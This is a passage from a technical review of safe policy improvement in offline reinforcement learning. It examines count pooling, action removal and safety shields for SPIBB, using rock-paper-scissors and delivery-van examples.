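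Rock-paper-scissors shows how large this effect can be. After the player chooses rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock or scissors with probability 0.3 each. The best reply is scissors, which gains 0.1 per round on average. But if rock by chance makes up more than a third of the observed moves, paper looks better than scissors. With 200 pooled samples, the estimates favour a wrong reply about one time in six, and the policy then repeats the mistake in every round that follows a rock. With 1,000 samples, this happens about one time in a hundred. Engelen and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed the losses, while pooling still saved data.

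They also point out that every observed loss was within the permitted ζ. For rock-paper-scissors, with δ = 0.05, they calculate a ζ of about 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. If the opponent's bias is equally strong after every move, every policy's expected return per round is between about −0.1 and 0.1. Over the 20 rounds of a game, expected returns are then between about −2 and 2, so no policy's expected return can be more than about 4 below another's.

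### Pooling breaks a condition of the proof

Engelen and colleagues argue that SPIBB's proof still holds with pooled counts because pooling only merges identical experiments. The experiments are identical for the first step after an action, but the 2019 proof requires N∧ logged runs of the whole option, which continues through bootstrapped actions until the policy may choose again. Samples pooled from elsewhere don't show what happens later in the option.

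The van with two depots illustrates the problem, this time with a log that the baseline itself collected. As before, staying earns 0.5, driving to the second depot is worth 0.3 under the baseline, and the baseline almost always stays. In 1,000 mornings it drove to the second depot six times. It used the bridge on three of those trips, and the bridge was open each time.

With a threshold of 10, ordinary SPIBB copies the baseline's small probability of driving over, which limits the possible loss. Pooling gives staying and driving over the same label because both have a certain outcome. Their joint count is at least 1,000, so the policy may choose freely between them. The bridge has its own unknown probability and a count of three, so SPIBB copies the baseline there and again overestimates the second depot's value at 0.8. It therefore sends the van to that depot every morning, and the true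 return drops from almost 0.5 to 0.3.

If the baseline makes three bridge trips per log on average, this happens in about 69% of logs. A higher threshold doesn't prevent it. In a log of a million mornings with the same six trips, the joint count would pass a threshold of a million. Since the statistical term in ζ shrinks as the threshold rises, the theorem would, at a high enough threshold, certify a gain of nearly 0.3 for a policy that loses 0.2. This objection is not from the literature, but the arithmetic can be checked by hand.

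Pooling is sound when no pair is bootstrapped, because every option then ends after one step. If a single parameter governs every move on the grid, all pairs pass the threshold together, so the problem doesn't arise. In other models, a possible fix is to use the pooled count only for pairs whose next states have no bootstrapped actions, and each pair's own count otherwise. The factored method of Simão and Spaan has the same weakness, because it can lead the policy into states that the baseline rarely visited.

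### Removing actions that cannot be best

The second method in the 2025 paper needs no data. Engelen and colleagues treat the environment as a second player who picks the next state from those that are possible. If this player tries to minimize the return, the best return the policy can secure is a lower limit on what it can achieve under any transition probabilities. If the player tries to maximize it, the result is an upper limit. An action is never optimal if its upper limit is below the lower limit of the state, so the method can remove it.

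For the single-depot van, the back road guarantees 0.6 and the ring road can never earn more than 0.5, so the method removes the ring road. It keeps the bridge, which earns 1 on a good morning. The method therefore reduces the number of choices that need data, but it does not reduce the risk of wrongly choosing the bridge when the log happens to contain too many good mornings.

When the two limits are equal, the method still removes the action if some policy keeps the guaranteed return and is certain to eventually reach a transition that improves on it.

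Removing actions reduced the data needed in Taxi and Pac-Man by a factor of about 100. In Taxi, combining it with pooling worked best. Removing actions had no effect in the other three tasks. On the grid, this is because a hostile player can push the agent away from the goal forever, so the guaranteed return is 0 and no action has an upper limit below that. In rock-paper-scissors, it is because a hostile opponent wins every round.

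A stricter version uses the formulas themselves. Suppose one action reaches a valuable state with probability p² and another reaches it with probability p. A hostile player could block both, so the first method can't distinguish them, but p² is smaller than p for every p between 0 and 1. Engelen and colleagues write such comparisons as systems of equations and inequalities and pass them to an SMT solver, which checks whether such a system has a solution.

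This was too slow. On the 25-cell grid, the solver Z3 took six hours to establish that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another solver, cvc5, had not finished after twelve hours. At six hours each, the grid's 100 pairs would take 25 days. Engelen and colleagues used default settings and a simple encoding, so it may be possible to speed this up.

To remove actions, the user must know the rewards and which transitions are possible. To pool counts, the user must know which state-action pairs share their probabilities and which outcomes correspond. Mistakes about these are hard to notice. For example, if moves in one seldom-visited cell slip 60% of the time instead of 25%, the pooled estimate stays near 25% however long the log is, and the cell's high pooled count makes the estimate look reliable.

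### Very low thresholds with a safety filter

Galesloot and colleagues set their thresholds of 3 and 7 by hand and offer no new rule for choosing them. Their protection comes from a shield, a filter that bans actions too likely to end in a state the user has marked as unsafe.

The shield starts from an interval around each estimated transition probability. For every action, it calculates the worst-case probability, over all models within the intervals, of either entering an unsafe state before reaching a target state or never reaching a target state. It bans the action unless that probability is below a limit θ, which was 0.01 in the Pacman game and 0.2 elsewhere. The shield takes the probability that the baseline gives to banned actions and splits it evenly among the allowed ones. SPIBB then copies this modified baseline wherever data is scarce.

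The intervals are very wide at first. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and split a failure probability of 0.1 among all possible transitions, of which their random MDPs have 800. The margin around each probability is then above 1 until a pair has five observations, and it is still 0.22 after 100. SPIBB with a threshold of 3 already acts on four observations, when the log has not yet narrowed the shield's intervals for that pair. With so little data, the help comes from the user's knowledge of which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe.

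The van's log lacked that knowledge. Suppose the owner marks "bridge closed" as unsafe and sets θ at 0.2. After three open trips, the interval still includes a closure rate of 85%, so the shield bans the bridge. If the bridge never closed, the ban would last until the log held about 55 trips across it. At the true rate of one closure in ten, the ban would last for about 220 trips. By then, the log would usually show that the bridge is a poor choice. During the ban, SPIBB would take the back road every morning and earn 0.6, more than the 0.582 it earns on the original log without a shield.

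In experiments with 1,000 repetitions per dataset size, the shielded versions did better on small datasets and about as well on large ones. Shielding usually improved the worst 1% of runs more than the average. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average return than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice, neither shielded nor unshielded policies learned from small datasets reached the goal, but only the unshielded ones fell into holes. A shield also improved a method that penalises uncertain values instead of using a count threshold, so the gain doesn't depend on using a threshold.

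The shield's limit applies to each decision separately, without accounting for risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the van where it was, with a safe alternative still available. A limit of 20% allows the action every time, but the chance of disaster over ten uses is 65%. In some states no action meets the limit. The shield then allows the least risky action and any others with nearly the same risk, without a guarantee that θ holds.

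The improvement guarantee also now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original one. The shielded baseline didn't collect the log, so the 2019 proof doesn't cover it. When the shield bans a common action, it may move much of that action's probability to allowed actions that rarely appear in the log.

A fixed θ suits some dataset sizes better than others. As the log grows, the intervals narrow and more actions pass, including some poor ones, so in some tasks the shielded baseline's return fell with more data. Galesloot and colleagues chose values that worked well for small datasets and used them for all sizes. Users of their method therefore have to choose both θ and the count threshold.
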